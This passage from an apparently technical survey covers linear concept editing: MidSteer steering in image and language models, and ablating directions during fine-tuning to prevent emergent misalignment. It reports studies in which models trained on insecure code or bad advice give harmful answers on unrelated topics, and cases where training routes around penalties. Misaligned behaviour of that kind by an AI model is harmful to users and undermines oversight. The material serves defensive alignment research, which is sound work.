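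If the target is the absence of the source, then g₂ = −g₁, and the edit subtracts twice as much as LEACE does. In the four-point dataset, where x₁ = x₂ + z, LEACE subtracts z from the horizontal coordinate, leaving x₂. Subtracting z twice gives x₂ − z, which reverses the attribute but keeps the copy of the height. The usual steering method reflects the vector, giving −x₂ − z, which reverses the copy of the height as well.

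Doubling works in both directions, so an edit meant only to turn horses into motorcycles also turns motorcycles into horses. The team tested this on the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. For horse prompts, all three methods lowered the CLIP score for "horse" from 71.0 to about 52 and raised the score for "motorcycle" from 49.1 to about 69. For motorcycle prompts, the motorcycle score fell from 70.7 to about 53 with the reflection and the doubled LEACE edit, but stayed at 70.7 with MidSteer. The theorem doesn't guarantee this result, because its condition doesn't cover inputs that already show the target. MidSteer leaves those inputs unchanged only if their score for "horse" is close to average.

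The results on language models are less clear. The team edited every self-attention layer of Llama-2-7B-chat to turn toxicity into helpfulness. On prompts that tend to provoke toxic replies, MidSteer lowered average toxicity from 0.371 to 0.281. Toxicity fell only to 0.344 when the team subtracted three times as much as LEACE does, and to 0.369 when they subtracted three times the component along the difference in means. MidSteer left helpfulness at 0.117, so it suppressed one concept without adding the other. The MidSteer edit was also five times as strong as the one in the theorem, so it no longer satisfies the covariance condition.

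An affine edit can be merged into the weights of the layer before it, so MidSteer adds no computation when the model runs. Gaintseva and colleagues compute Σxx once per model, apparently without any edits running. If so, the statistics are out of date after the first edited layer. Concept scrubbing avoids this problem by fitting each layer's edit in order.

### Deleting directions during fine-tuning

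Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour elsewhere. For example, some models trained on code with security holes give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning to prevent such side effects. As Drake and Eberstadt (2026) describe in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, the method first finds directions for the unwanted concept, using either principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder (a network that splits a vector into many features, only a few of which are active at once). It then uses projections to delete these directions on every pass during fine-tuning. The finished model runs without the projections.

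If the later layers receive Px, with P = I − vvᵀ, moving x along v does not change the loss. The gradient with respect to x therefore has no component along v, so training gains nothing by moving the vectors in that direction, and the model has to learn the task by other means.

According to Drake and Eberstadt, the method cut misalignment from insecure code about tenfold on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold on Mistral-Small-24B. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) notes that the method has been tried only on these two models, and that someone has to interpret the features of each new model.

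Drake and Eberstadt tried a version with a single direction, estimated from the answers of a model that was already misaligned. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code using LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Without an edit, 4.75% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were coherent but misaligned. Deleting the direction during training reduced this to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they deleted a random direction. This gap held across three training runs.

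The model still learned some of its task. It wrote insecure code in 8.0% of coherent code samples, compared with 10.4% for the random control and 27.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. If the measurements are comparable, projecting out even a random direction weakened the training. Changing the training prompt to present the insecure code as a requested security exercise worked better than editing vectors, reducing misalignment to zero.

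In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) deleted a larger subspace and found a stronger effect. The subspace was estimated before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on identical responses, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious, and took the directions from the differences between the model's vectors. Deleting this subspace during training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while deleting a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%.

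But the model's score for giving the bad advice it was being trained on fell from 0.902 to 0. The deletion may have stopped the model from learning to give the advice at all, and not just from misbehaving on other topics. Insecure code is easier to separate from general misbehaviour than bad advice is, which may explain why some of the narrow skill survived in the experiment with code.

The method can also discourage a model from using ordinary shortcuts. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) blocked features of ClinicalBERT, a model for medical text, during fine-tuning. Blocking features related to artefacts in the data improved the model's predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse, so the improvement came from the choice of features.

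Deleting the subspace after training is less effective. In Nadaf's experiment, deleting it while the model generated answers removed only 36% of the misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt reduced misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8% in a finished model trained on bad medical advice.

### Can training route around the deletion?

*LEACE* suggested scrubbing a concept during training, but left open whether the model would learn to bypass the constraint by encoding the concept nonlinearly. The evidence so far comes from small changes to fine-tuning, and the results vary with the kind of constraint.

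Penalties are the easiest corrections to evade, because they discourage the use of a direction but leave it useful. Nadaf cites two examples. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised features linked to misalignment, the misalignment returned during a second pass through the data. When Chen and colleagues penalised a trait's direction, the model learned to represent the trait along other directions. Nadaf's projection remained effective after a second pass.

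Subtracting an unwanted direction during training can increase the behavior it was meant to reduce. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted cv, a multiple of the misalignment direction v, while training all the weights of Qwen2.5 models on bad medical advice. The share of misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter one. Subtracting random directions did not raise the share. Unlike a projection, subtracting cv leaves the gradient along v intact, so training can cancel the shift by adding cv back, and the added part remains when the subtraction stops.

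They conclude that removing a direction can backfire when the training data are openly harmful. The experiment does not establish this, because it tested subtraction, not deletion. Deletion worked for Nadaf on openly bad advice, but with LoRA instead of full training, so comparing the two studies does not show which difference mattered.

The constraint's effect also depends on whether it applies to vectors or to weights. Nadaf prevented the weights that write into the vectors from changing along the subspace, but misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the constraint. This is probably because weights that haven't changed along a direction can still produce different outputs along it when their inputs from earlier layers change. Removing the subspace from the weights of a finished model also failed. When Nadaf estimated the directions again, about 97% of the new estimate lay inside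 the subspace he had removed.

Finally, a direction fixed in advance may be slightly wrong for the model that training produces. *The Birth of Bias* (van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues, 2022) tracked how a small language model represented gender as it trained on Wikipedia. The dimension that best predicted gender kept changing during the first third of the first pass through the data, then settled. Fine-tuning starts from a settled model, but its results still vary. When Drake and Eberstadt estimated the misalignment direction from separate runs on the same insecure code, the cosines between the estimates were 0.75 to 0.84. At a cosine of 0.8, deleting one estimate leaves 36% of the squared length of another, which may be why their deletion reduced misalignment without eliminating it.
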